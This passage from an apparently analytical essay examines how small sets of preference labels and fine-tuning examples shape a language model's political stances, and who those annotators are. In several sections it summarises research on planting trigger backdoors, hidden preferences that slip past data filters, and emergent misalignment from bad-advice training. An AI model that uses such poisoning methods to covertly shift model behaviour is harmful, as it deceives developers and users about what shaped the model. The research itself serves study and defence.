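The earlier example had 33 labels for the supportive answer and 27 for the neutral one. If we again assume that the model adopts the majority position, adding neutral labels until they outnumber the supportive ones would make its stance neutral.

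| Dataset | Labels on the topic | Added labels that reverse the majority | Added labels as a share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 labels | 33 to 27 | 7 | 0.012% |
| 600,000 labels, with the extra ones all on other subjects | 33 to 27 | 7 | 0.0012% |
| 600,000 labels, with ten times as many on the topic | 330 to 270 | 61 | 0.010% |

If only unrelated data is added to the dataset, the number of labels needed to shift a stance stays the same, so their percentage of the dataset falls. If data on the topic grows in proportion to the rest, the percentage stays about the same and the number rises. A developer who knows only the size of the dataset can't tell whether to use the number or the percentage.

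When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only if a trigger was present, they also found that the number of altered examples mattered most. They paired every altered example with one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger, so only the amount of harmless data varied independently. The result is good evidence that unrelated data doesn't weaken a narrowly trained behavior, but little evidence of what happens when most examples on the same subject train the opposite behavior.

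The 250-document figure therefore doesn't carry over to stances. The trigger was a simple rule that nothing else in the data contradicted, and 100 documents were still too few. In a separate test with a different trigger, further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the response, so a learned response can weaken even if later data never contradicts it.

### From one political subject to another

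Labels on other subjects can shift a stance too. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on examples about gender and sexuality, then tested it on economics, race and immigration. On economics and race, where the model started moderately left-leaning, 100 left-leaning examples moved its scores further left, to nearly −1, and using 500 made little further difference. Training on 100 right-leaning examples moved both scores clearly to the right. On immigration, where the model started nearly neutral, 100 left-leaning examples moved its score to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning ones had almost no effect.

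So the number of examples needed also depends on which way they lean. Someone who tried only the right-leaning examples would have concluded that 100 examples about gender can't shift the model's stance on immigration.

Chen and colleagues then mixed 1,000 of the gender examples into the 52,000 ordinary instructions of the Alpaca dataset. They still saw substantial shifts on the other topics compared with training on Alpaca alone. The gender examples made up about 1.9% of that mixture, roughly 20 times the share that Ceron and colleagues counted for migration in the preference data.

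The slant can be much milder. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 dry, defensible answers about subjects such as economics or workplace policy. The economics answers mentioned no parties or politicians. GPT-4.1 then answered questions in ten topic categories outside the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment, and another model scored its answers from 0 to 1. In the table, a positive change is a shift to the left.

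| Training answers | Number | Average change on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| Practical business questions, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Practical business questions, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice that stresses systemic causes | 50 | +0.152 |

The 50 workplace answers had nearly as much effect as the 200 left-leaning economics answers. Even "balanced" economics answers moved the model somewhat to the right, so neutral training data may be hard to find.

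Other results were weaker. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of generic data, the left-leaning economics model kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning one stayed significantly shifted in only two of the ten categories. The economics data moved a different model, Gemma 3 12B, by only +0.09 and −0.04. GPT-4.1's training went through each dataset four times and updated the model after every example, so 200 examples meant 800 updates. Developers don't usually train that heavily on such a small group of examples.

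The effects of preference labels can similarly spread to topics the labels don't cover, but less evenly. Törnberg and colleagues repeated their experiment without any training questions from one of four broad political areas, then tested the models on that area. The two Qwen copies still differed on 39.8% of the questions, or 33.7% with another prompt format, and the differences followed party lines. For Mistral, the political pattern was stable mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies also gave different answers, but the differences didn't consistently match the politics of the feedback.

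Training a model on sports preferences may be enough to shift its political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that two versions of a Qwen model, one trained to support coastal teams and the other southern teams, both occasionally gave political answers far from the original model's.

### Labels with no visible politics

Most labels in a real dataset concern ordinary tasks, so it matters whether those labels can also convey annotators' opinions to a model. In one experiment, researchers took about 600 preference pairs per country from PRISM participants in the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, excluding conversations in which participants had been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen 2.5 0.5B on each country's pairs, then compared the copies' answers with national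 opinion surveys.

They found no reliable sign that any copy had picked up the opinions of its raters' country. All four copies matched American and British opinion better than Chilean or Mexican opinion. The copy trained on British feedback even matched Chilean opinion very slightly better than the copy trained on Chilean feedback did. The American and British copies differed a little in style, and the American one used more colons.

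Of these tests, this one is the closest to ordinary human feedback, and its result is evidence against the idea that annotators' politics easily influence a model through neutral labels. But the model was very small and there were few labels, so a weak effect could have gone undetected.

Preference labels can pass a planted preference from one model to another, even when the labeled text is only numbers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a Qwen model write sequences of numbers. A second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, then chose the winning sequence in each pair. After DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs, the first copy generally showed a stronger preference for that animal than a control model did. When the researchers swapped the winners and losers, the preference was weaker. Both versions used the same sequences, so the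 difference came from the labels. The effect was weak for pandas, and using two copies of one model probably made the transfer easier.

Ordinary preference data also contains subsets that can instill a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on pairs with a hidden statistical link to a trait strengthened that trait more than DPO on random pairs. The effect appeared even in four models unrelated to the one used to help select the pairs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses the same selection method, and the share of pairs it selected ranged from the top 5% of those that favored the trait in a Stack Exchange dataset to all such pairs in another dataset.

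Someone had to search the data to find those subsets, as with the two votes that changed the leader on Chatbot Arena. In the full dataset, pairs that pull the other way may cancel out their effect. The subsets therefore show how far a selected part of the data could push a model, but they don't measure the effect of the whole dataset.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether SFT data can pass on a hidden preference. They used short answers to everyday requests, written by a model instructed to favor a country, a leader or a religion, and removed every answer that visibly referred to the target. After training on this data with a random 10% removed, GPT-4.1 named the target as its favorite in 80% of tests for Ronald Reagan, 64% for Catholicism, 50% for the United Kingdom and 33% for Stalin. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never did. Removing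 the examples that a well-informed filter flagged as suspicious, at most about 6% of the total, didn't reliably prevent the effect either.

In this case the effect depended on the share of altered answers, not their number. Mixing 2,000 altered answers with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. A likely reason is that the clean answers competed directly with the altered ones, since both were ordinary replies to ordinary requests. The main datasets in *Phantom Transfer* consisted entirely of altered answers, so the large effects don't show that a few hidden examples would be enough. Naming a favorite is also a much narrower behavior than taking a position across 50 questions about immigration.

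### Bad advice and the choice of examples

The same kind of spread occurs outside politics. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many examples this takes and how much the choice of examples matters.

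Researchers trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, most of which had nothing to do with careers, and had another model judge the answers. About 45% were misaligned, compared with less than 5% before training. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or 295, produced a slightly higher rate than training on the full set.

The choice of examples made a large difference. When the researchers ranked the examples by estimated influence or harmfulness and trained on a selected 5%, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%. A single pass over only 1% of the data, or 59 examples, produced little misalignment. Repeating the 59 most influential examples until the model had trained for as long as on the full set brought most of the misalignment back, but repeating the 59 least influential ones barely raised the rate.

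A set of 59 examples can therefore be enough or far too few, depending on which examples it contains and how often the model trains on them. The ranking also depends on the model. For Olmo 3, other models' rankings worked less well than its own, and some models' rankings of the career examples were negatively correlated.

Paulo and colleagues couldn't fully explain why some examples had more influence. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to rank higher, but selecting examples by such traits changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. These were SFT examples that all pushed in the same direction, so the percentages aren't estimates for mixed preference labels.

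### Why a few examples spread so far

One explanation is that the examples select a persona. During pretraining, a model learns to write like many kinds of people, including careless and malicious ones. If every new example gives bad advice, shifting toward a character who gives bad advice lowers the loss on all of them at once, and the model also picks up that character's other habits. A few hundred examples could be enough because the model can already write as this character, and the examples only have to make it do so more often.

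Paulo and colleagues cite two findings that support this account. Wang and colleagues found features inside a model that correspond to harmful personas. Strengthening these features raised misalignment, and weakening them lowered it but didn't eliminate it. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that training on insecure code didn't cause broad misalignment if the prompts said the code was for teaching, so that the person writing the same flawed code no longer seemed malicious.

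Graham and colleagues trained a model on the opinions of a snobbish classical-music expert. The model then gave right-leaning answers about transgender people but left-leaning ones about the environment. This pattern looks more like the views of a particular character than a uniform shift to the right.

A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget some of its earlier safety training, which probably contributes to some harmful answers. But forgetting can't easily explain why fine-tuning on left-leaning and right-leaning economics answers pushed the model in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues also found that harmless versions of the same datasets didn't cause comparable misalignment.

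Superposition is another rival explanation. A network represents more features than it can store separately, so the features overlap, and strengthening one can strengthen others. Minegishi and colleagues, whom Graham and colleagues cite, attribute emergent misalignment to this overlap. On this account, training a model on economics could shift its stance on immigration without the model adopting a character.

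Word association may also play a part. Graham and colleagues asked their models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, where a conservative persona has no obvious reason to prefer the right. The models trained on right-leaning economics chose options such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 54% to 55% of the time, up from 47% before training. The models trained on left-leaning economics chose them 39% to 42% of the time.

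These accounts can all be partly true, but they have different consequences for stances. If labels select a persona, a stance on immigration could change along with the character's other opinions, and someone who counted only the immigration labels would miss the cause. If overlapping features matter more, changes should spread less evenly and differ between models, as they did for Mistral and GPT-OSS. The persona account seems most convincing for bad advice, where the examples suggest an obvious character. It is much less clear that a single character would fit ordinary preference labels, which come from many people and often conflict.

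### Why a sufficient set may not be the cause

Suppose 20 contractors had each written 295 of the 5,900 bad-advice examples, with the questions divided among them at random. Any one contractor's examples alone would have been enough to produce roughly the full misalignment rate. But no single contractor's examples would have been necessary, because Paulo and colleagues could remove a random 20% of the data, equal to the work of four contractors, with hardly any effect.

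New examples can also override a stance that came from an earlier stage of training, and existing labels are usually much weaker than the ones in these experiments. Suppose the 60 immigration labels, again split 33 to 27, each come from a pair with a value gap of 0.14, about a tenth of the maximum. If a label's effect is proportional to its gap, the net majority of 6 labels has about the same effect as 0.6 of a pair with the widest possible gap. A set of 100 one-sided pairs with the widest gap would have more than 160 times that effect. Real training isn't this simple, but the comparison shows why success with 100 slanted examples is little evidence of what the 60 labels already in the data do.

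Adding labels is equivalent to a removal test only when researchers train one model without the 60 real labels and another with them, keeping everything else the same. The experiments with added data use new examples that someone wrote or selected to push in one direction, so they show how easily a developer or a group of users could change a stance. To find out where the present stance came from, researchers have to test the labels that the model trained on.

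## Whose judgment a small set of labels represents

A count of 60 labels about immigration doesn't show whether they came from 60 people or from three. Anyone asking whether the model's resulting stance is legitimate would want to know who supplied the labels.

### Who the annotators were

Early chatbots learned from small groups of people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset came from 115 people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data.

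Later research datasets drew on far more people. The figures in the table come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset.

| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Median per person | People per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

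One judge per comparison seems to be normal. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four judgments of each comparison, but trains on one chosen at random to imitate typical practice.

Companies have become less open about their annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents for six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. A few early documents describe groups of 30 to 40 annotators, most of them highly educated and under 35, but the documents for recent models contain no such information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100. The index covers where data workers live, how companies pay them and what instructions they receive, but not how many people labeled a given topic. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found that academic papers also often leave out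 annotators' backgrounds, training and agreement rates. No company appears to publish how many people labeled its data on any single contested question.

### From 60 labels to a dozen people

A rough estimate is still possible. If person $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the labels, the effective number of people is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The effective number of annotators equals the actual number if everyone contributes equally, and it approaches 1 if one person supplies nearly all the labels. If 20 of HH-RLHF's 115 annotators supplied 80% of the labels in equal shares, and the other 95 split the rest equally, the effective number would be about 31.

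If 60 immigration labels were independent draws from HH-RLHF, they would come from about 30 different people on average. But the dataset's conversations typically had about four comparisons each, so if each conversation stayed on one topic, the 60 labels would come from 15 conversations with about 12 people.

For InstructGPT the number could be even smaller. Contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons, and usually only one contractor did each ranking. Sixty labels could therefore come from ten rankings or as few as two. OpenAI averaged the loss over all the comparisons in a ranking, so a ranking of nine responses counted no more than a ranking of four.

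When annotators choose their own topics, the labels on a question can come from an even narrower group of people. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose what to discuss, so one person who cared about immigration could have supplied most of the labels on it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region.

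When fewer people supply the labels, the majority depends more on chance. In the earlier example, 60 independent labels from a population with a 55% lean had about an 18% chance of producing a majority for the other side. If 12 people supply five labels each and always choose according to their own views, that chance rises to about 26%, with another 21% chance of a tie. A single annotator can also decide the majority. Reversing the 33–27 majority took seven removals, and an annotator who favored the supportive answer throughout two conversations would have supplied eight labels.

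### Disagreement between people and within them

Overall agreement rates are a poor guide to agreement on a topic with so few labels. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Two random people from a population split 55–45 on immigration would agree 50.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. If only one label in a thousand concerned immigration, such low agreement would barely affect the overall rate.

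Some disagreement comes from asking annotators to judge several things at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.7% when they gave one combined judgment.

People also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that each PRISM participant gave to very similar exchanges. The median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 56.4% of these pairs. When all annotators' pairs were pooled, the figure was 19.9%, so annotators with many similar pairs must have been more consistent than the median annotator. One participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another.

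In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping as many annotators at random would also flip some verdicts. But the more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering for consistency also favored the view that the prompts were harmful.

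### When is it wrong for a few people to decide?

Whose judgment the labels represent depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. In *evidence*, they help the developer learn something, such as whether a claim is true or what the public finds offensive. In *authority*, they decide on the public's behalf, and the developer has reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees.

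The common objection that a few annotators don't represent the public matters a great deal under authority, but not under extension, where a developer wants its own judgment applied and should hire people who think as it does. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting random groups of PRISM participants pick one language model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white Americans picked models that served the US sample as a whole at least as well but served non-white participants worse.

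On ordinary tasks, the choice of annotators may matter less. OpenAI's reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of contractors whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors. But all the contractors had come through the same hiring process, and the tasks were only occasionally controversial. On political questions, Törnberg and colleagues' simulated audiences did make models diverge.

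One reply is that a small panel can be more legitimate than a much larger group of users. Coyne argues that annotators can gain some authority if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to give them a real say. Twelve citizens chosen by lot, who know what they are deciding and have time to discuss it, might have a better claim to decide than 10,000 users whose clicks happened to involve immigration. This is a convincing defense of panels, but it doesn't apply to the 12 crowdworkers in the example, because they didn't know they were acting as one.

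Discussion can also change the result. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on difficulty, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The researchers may have corrected each other's mistakes, or some may have given in.

A second objection is that annotators didn't know they were deciding a public question. OpenAI's instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that such wording leaves annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Even a badly informed voter knows there is an election, whereas someone who picks the better-written of two answers about immigration isn't voting on immigration. How much this matters depends on whether annotators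 would choose differently if they knew how developers would use their labels. Coyne calls for research on how instructions affect annotators' judgments.

The objection from chance is harder to answer when labels are few, because it applies even to a well-informed random sample. Chance can be fair when everyone eligible could have taken part, as in an election decided by a few votes, or when everyone has a known chance of selection, as in a fair lottery for choosing legislators, which some philosophers defend. Neither condition is met if one crowdworker's two conversations happened to tip the model's stance.

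Developers can reply that the decision was theirs. Ouyang and colleagues write that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". This rightly makes the company responsible, since it chose the annotators, the guidelines and the training settings. But if the guidelines didn't cover immigration, the contractors' own views may have shaped the model's stance on it, and the company would then be responsible for a stance it had never considered.

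Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its model's behavior as the judgment of independent people while keeping control of the process. For half of the model families Chalkidis examined, the documents didn't state who chose the training goals.

If the stance instead comes from thousands of labels about tone and hedging, perhaps nobody chose it. No annotator then has much power over the stance, but the public has no more say than if a dozen annotators had decided it. A dozen identifiable annotators would at least be easier to question or replace, so spreading influence more widely doesn't necessarily make a stance more legitimate.

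### Counting labels or counting people

Even a well-chosen group needs a rule for combining its judgments. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, should guide the use of diverse human feedback. Ordinary preference training already counts each label as a vote, though developers rarely describe this as a rule for combining judgments.

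Suppose one annotator supplied 13 of the 33 supportive labels and four others supplied five each, while seven people supplied the 27 neutral ones. The supportive answer would have more labels even though fewer people chose it. A developer could give each person equal weight by dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels its annotator supplied on the topic. This requires knowing who supplied each label, which the public version of HH-RLHF doesn't show but PRISM and Community Alignment do. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each annotator's judgments, and notes that HelpSteer2, a dataset first released with only averages, later included them.

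The form of the question can matter as much as the weights. Suppose 40% of people like the supportive answer best, 35% the opposing one and 25% the neutral one, and everyone who favors either side ranks neutral second. If annotators rank all three answers, the way InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses, neutral beats supportive by 60 to 40 and opposing by 65 to 35. If they only pick a favorite, as in Community Alignment, and the developer counts that pick as a win over each alternative, neutral loses to supportive by 25 to 40 and to opposing by 25 to 35. So the same people could produce a neutral model or a supportive one.

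The philosopher Iason Gabriel is skeptical of simply following people's preferences. In a 2020 paper that Ouyang and colleagues discuss, he distinguishes among instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and argues for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. People who will never agree about immigration might still agree on a principle for how a chatbot should discuss it, and that principle would apply no matter how few labels dealt with immigration.

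### What the remedies do when labels are few

Public-input exercises try to find such principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, as Coyne describes it, an outside group chosen to be representative selects the principles, and a model uses them to judge responses. A vote on a principle affects every pair to which the principle applies, so a topic with 60 pairs can get as much public input as one with 6,000. But if the principle only requires fairness, the model's judgments still determine what counts as a fair answer about immigration. OpenAI's collective alignment work has compared public views with the company's written rules for model behavior. OpenAI decides which rules to change, so the public mostly provides evidence for those decisions.

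Summarizing what the public wants is also difficult. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested the text-comparison models that such exercises might use to group written opinions. For each of 875 opinions, a model had to rate a restatement in different words as a closer match than a similarly worded statement of the opposite position. Four standard models did this correctly only 6% to 48% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Special training improved the results, and platforms that group people by their votes avoid this problem.

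A written specification is the most direct way to keep chance from deciding a model's stance. One sentence from the developer can settle how the model should treat immigration, and if the sentence is public, people can criticize it. But the specification represents the public's judgment only if the public had a say in writing it. Coyne accepts that developers may set a model's style, partly because the product is theirs, but recommends giving representative annotators authority over political controversies, including whether the model should take a position at all.

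Balanced sampling may not make the labels on a particular topic representative, because a dataset's labelers can match the census overall while all its immigration labels come from a dozen people. The developer would need many people to judge the pairs on that topic. If the population is split 55–45, a random sample of about 270 people would have roughly a 5% chance of producing a majority for the less popular side. If each person judged ten pairs at one to ten dollars per label, the total would be $2,700 to $27,000, which is affordable for one topic but expensive for thousands.

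Annotators also need real alternatives to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with English answers from 21 models. On two broad scales of values, the models' answers matched 41% of people's preferences. An ordinary set of four sampled answers included one with traditional values 15% of the time on average. Requesting diverse answers, as Community Alignment does, raised this to 60%.

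In training experiments, the more varied answers also made it much easier to teach a model a chosen set of values. GPT-4o both picked the winning answers and judged the trained models, so these experiments don't show whether people would be more satisfied. When a topic has few labels, more varied answers let annotators express their views more clearly, but probably also give each annotator more influence over the model.

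If a model is deliberately neutral, it matters less which side a few labels favored. Someone still has to decide which questions are contested and what counts as balanced, and Graham and colleagues' results suggest this is difficult. A model can be neutral without refusing to answer, and in PRISM, refusals lowered participants' ratings more than disclaimers about having no personal opinions did.

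### When no person judged the pair

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes an open mixture of 796,391 preference samples, about 43% of which are UltraFeedback samples labeled by GPT-4. Sixty immigration labels from GPT-4 all reflect one model's judgment. More labels from GPT-4 can average out some random errors, but not a consistent lean.

Labels from GPT-4 can make a stance look secure. If GPT-4 has a slight but consistent bias toward supportive answers, the split might be 60–0 instead of 33–27. Reversing the majority would then take 31 flipped labels instead of 4, even though one judge has replaced about 12. But changing one sentence in GPT-4's instructions might reverse all 60 labels.

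Coyne describes using written principles with a model judge as a mixture of roles. The developer extends its own judgment by choosing the principles, while the judge model supplies a sense of what the words mean, learned from its pretraining text. Some of that sense may reflect community standards, but the people who wrote that text weren't asked about these responses and aren't a representative group. The developer also can't attribute the result to annotators, since none were involved.

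Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM's ratings to calibrate model judges against a more diverse group of people. For immigration, a developer could ask a few hundred randomly chosen people to judge the 60 pairs, then compare their choices with the model's and revise the model's instructions where the choices differ. Those people would then influence every later label the model produced on the topic, as long as the revised instructions also worked on new pairs.

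## Auditing a stance and keeping it stable

A developer who wants to know why a model supports immigration has the labels, the training code and earlier versions of the model, none of which outsiders usually have. But a competent outsider could trace one stance of an open model back to its labels.

### An audit of one stance

Before looking at any labels, the auditor should publish the test questions, their paraphrases, the scoring method and the smallest change that will count, such as a 10-point drop in supportive answers. Otherwise the auditor could easily find a wording that makes some labels seem to matter.

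To set the noise threshold, the auditor trains the model several times on identical data with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that results varied between such runs by roughly twice the error bar researchers usually quote. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points and the auditor trains six models per version, a difference of less than about 4 points between two averages could easily be due to chance.

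The next step is to find the labels on the topic. Suppose a language model reads all 60,000 pairs and picks out 48 about immigration. If the auditor reads 300 of the remaining pairs and finds no others, up to 1% of the rest could still be about immigration, which is 600 pairs. A second, independent search is a better check. If a keyword search finds 50 pairs and 40 of them are also on the first list, the total is probably about $50\times48/40=60$, so the combined list of 58 misses about two. This assumes the two searches miss pairs for unrelated reasons, but both could miss a pair that avoids all the obvious words.

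The auditor then runs the retraining test outlined earlier, removing the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 pairs or as many random ones on the topic. With six runs of each version and of the unmodified one, that makes 54. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Labels removed | Average drop in support | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 points | −2 to 6 |
| 10 | 7 points | 3 to 11 |
| 20 | 12 points | 8 to 16 |
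| 40 | 15 points | 11 to 19 |

The average drop reaches 10 points at about 16 labels. Removing 5 clearly isn't enough and removing 40 clearly is, so the auditor could report a deciding set of about 16 labels, with a range of 6 to 40. The lower end is less certain than the upper end, because a different set of five labels that the ranking missed might have been enough. The auditor should also repeat the most important comparison with new seeds.

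If removing 16 random labels on the topic changes the stance as much as removing the top 16, the stance has a narrow margin and no particular labels are responsible. If removing all 60 labels on the topic changes nothing, the auditor has to look next at SFT examples and at labels about general traits such as hedging.

### What the auditor needs

| Requirement | Olmo 3 | A typical closed model |
|---|---|---|
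| Preference pairs with both responses | Public | Secret |
| Who judged each pair | Mostly nobody, since the larger model's response wins by rule | Secret |
| The model before preference training | Public | Unavailable |
| Training recipe | Public | Secret |
| Computing power | Any group that can afford the runs | Only the developer can retrain |
| Answers to test questions | Available | Available |

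Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, said in a quote published by Ai2 that this access mattered because they could change one component of Olmo's training and compare the result with the official checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

An outsider can measure a closed model's stance and track it across versions. If the company sells fine-tuning, the outsider can also add training examples, as Graham and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, but cannot remove any of the original ones.

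An auditor can't use Olmo 3's preference pairs to measure how much influence a dozen annotators have, because hardly any annotators were involved. The auditor could instead train an open base model on PRISM or Community Alignment, which identify the annotators, and remove one person's labels at a time. The auditor could then report the size of the deciding set in people as well as labels.

### What European law makes public

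The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so preference data is in scope. The required detail is slight:

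- For labels from hired annotators, the company answers yes or no to having used "other" sources and describes them in a narrative.
- For feedback from AI models, it names the models or, if they aren't on the market, gives some information about them.
- For data from users' interactions, it answers yes or no and describes the products that collected it.
- For public datasets, it has to name only those that exceed 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text. A preference dataset of 378,000 pairs with 1,000 tokens each has about 0.4 billion tokens, while 3% of a trillion tokens is 30 billion.

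The template doesn't cover the number of labels, their topics, the number of people who supplied them or the instructions those people received. Under the notice, companies also don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. An auditor could therefore use a summary to confirm that a company used human feedback, but not to find any labels about immigration.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four such summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. It found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Three of the five documents earned full marks for transparency on synthetic and other data, the section that covers most preference labels. A company can therefore meet the template's requirements for that section and still reveal almost nothing about a model's stance.

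That search was done before enforcement began. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on August 2, 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Regulators may therefore learn more than the public does. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2, 2025.

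### Easy to trace or hard to tip

If 16 labels decide a stance, a developer can read them in a few minutes, ask who supplied them and replace them. But a careless annotator or someone tampering with the data could also change the stance with very few labels. A stance that comes from 20,000 labels about committing to a position is much harder for either of them to change. However, nobody can explain it by reading the labels, and correcting it would change the model's answers on many other subjects.

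A developer can avoid part of this trade-off, because a large set of labels can still be easy to find. Suppose several hundred people supply 2,000 labels on immigration under one published guideline, and 55% favor the supportive answer. Reversing that majority would require removing 201 supportive labels instead of 7, and anyone with the dataset could look up the labels and the guideline. The main obstacle is that collecting this many labels for each of thousands of contested questions would be expensive.

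Balanced stances may be especially easy to change. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's, and then tried several ways of changing the models' answers. One method that required no retraining flipped 58% of the answers of Llama models that had matched the two parties about equally often throughout training, but only 2% for models that had leaned Republican throughout. The balanced models took one party's side on some questions and the other's on the rest, so a model that learned to present both sides of every question might be harder to change.

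### Preferences described in words

A list of 16 labels shows which responses won, but not why. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each of two options and condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition. They found a direction for each dimension in the numbers that represent an option's meaning. A preference model then learns how much weight $\theta$ a person gives to each dimension:

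$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;-\sum_t\log\sigma(\theta^\top u_t)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2.$$

The vector $u_t$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected options on the named dimensions in choice $t$. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights toward $\bar\theta$, which comes from the person's corrections to statements such as "you like emotional depth". The parameter $\mu$ sets how much these corrections count.

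About 900 people each made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. The named dimensions predicted other choices 8.1 percentage points better on dilemmas and 6.8 points better on films than the same number of random directions did. Letting people correct the statements added 2.3 to 4.5 points on dilemmas. On films, one way of correcting them added 2.6 points and another added nothing, yet people preferred the resulting summaries in both cases. A description can therefore seem right to the person it describes without being more accurate, so an auditor should check that it predicts labels the method hasn't used.

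Descriptions in words could help most with diffuse stances, where the list of examples is too long to read. An auditor could test a statement such as "prefers answers that commit to a side", and a developer could correct it once instead of relabeling thousands of pairs. The method isn't ready for this, partly because people in these experiments corrected small models of their own tastes rather than a chatbot's reward model. For chatbot responses, the 15 dimensions also captured only 6% of the variation, compared with 15% for moral dilemmas, and they included general qualities like conciseness and clarity. Applying the method to immigration pairs alone might produce more political dimensions, if a dataset had enough of those pairs.

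### A new random seed

A stance can change even if the developer retrains the same model on the same labels. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three random seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving different answers when the same facts are worded differently. The biases varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did, but the seed had only a small effect.

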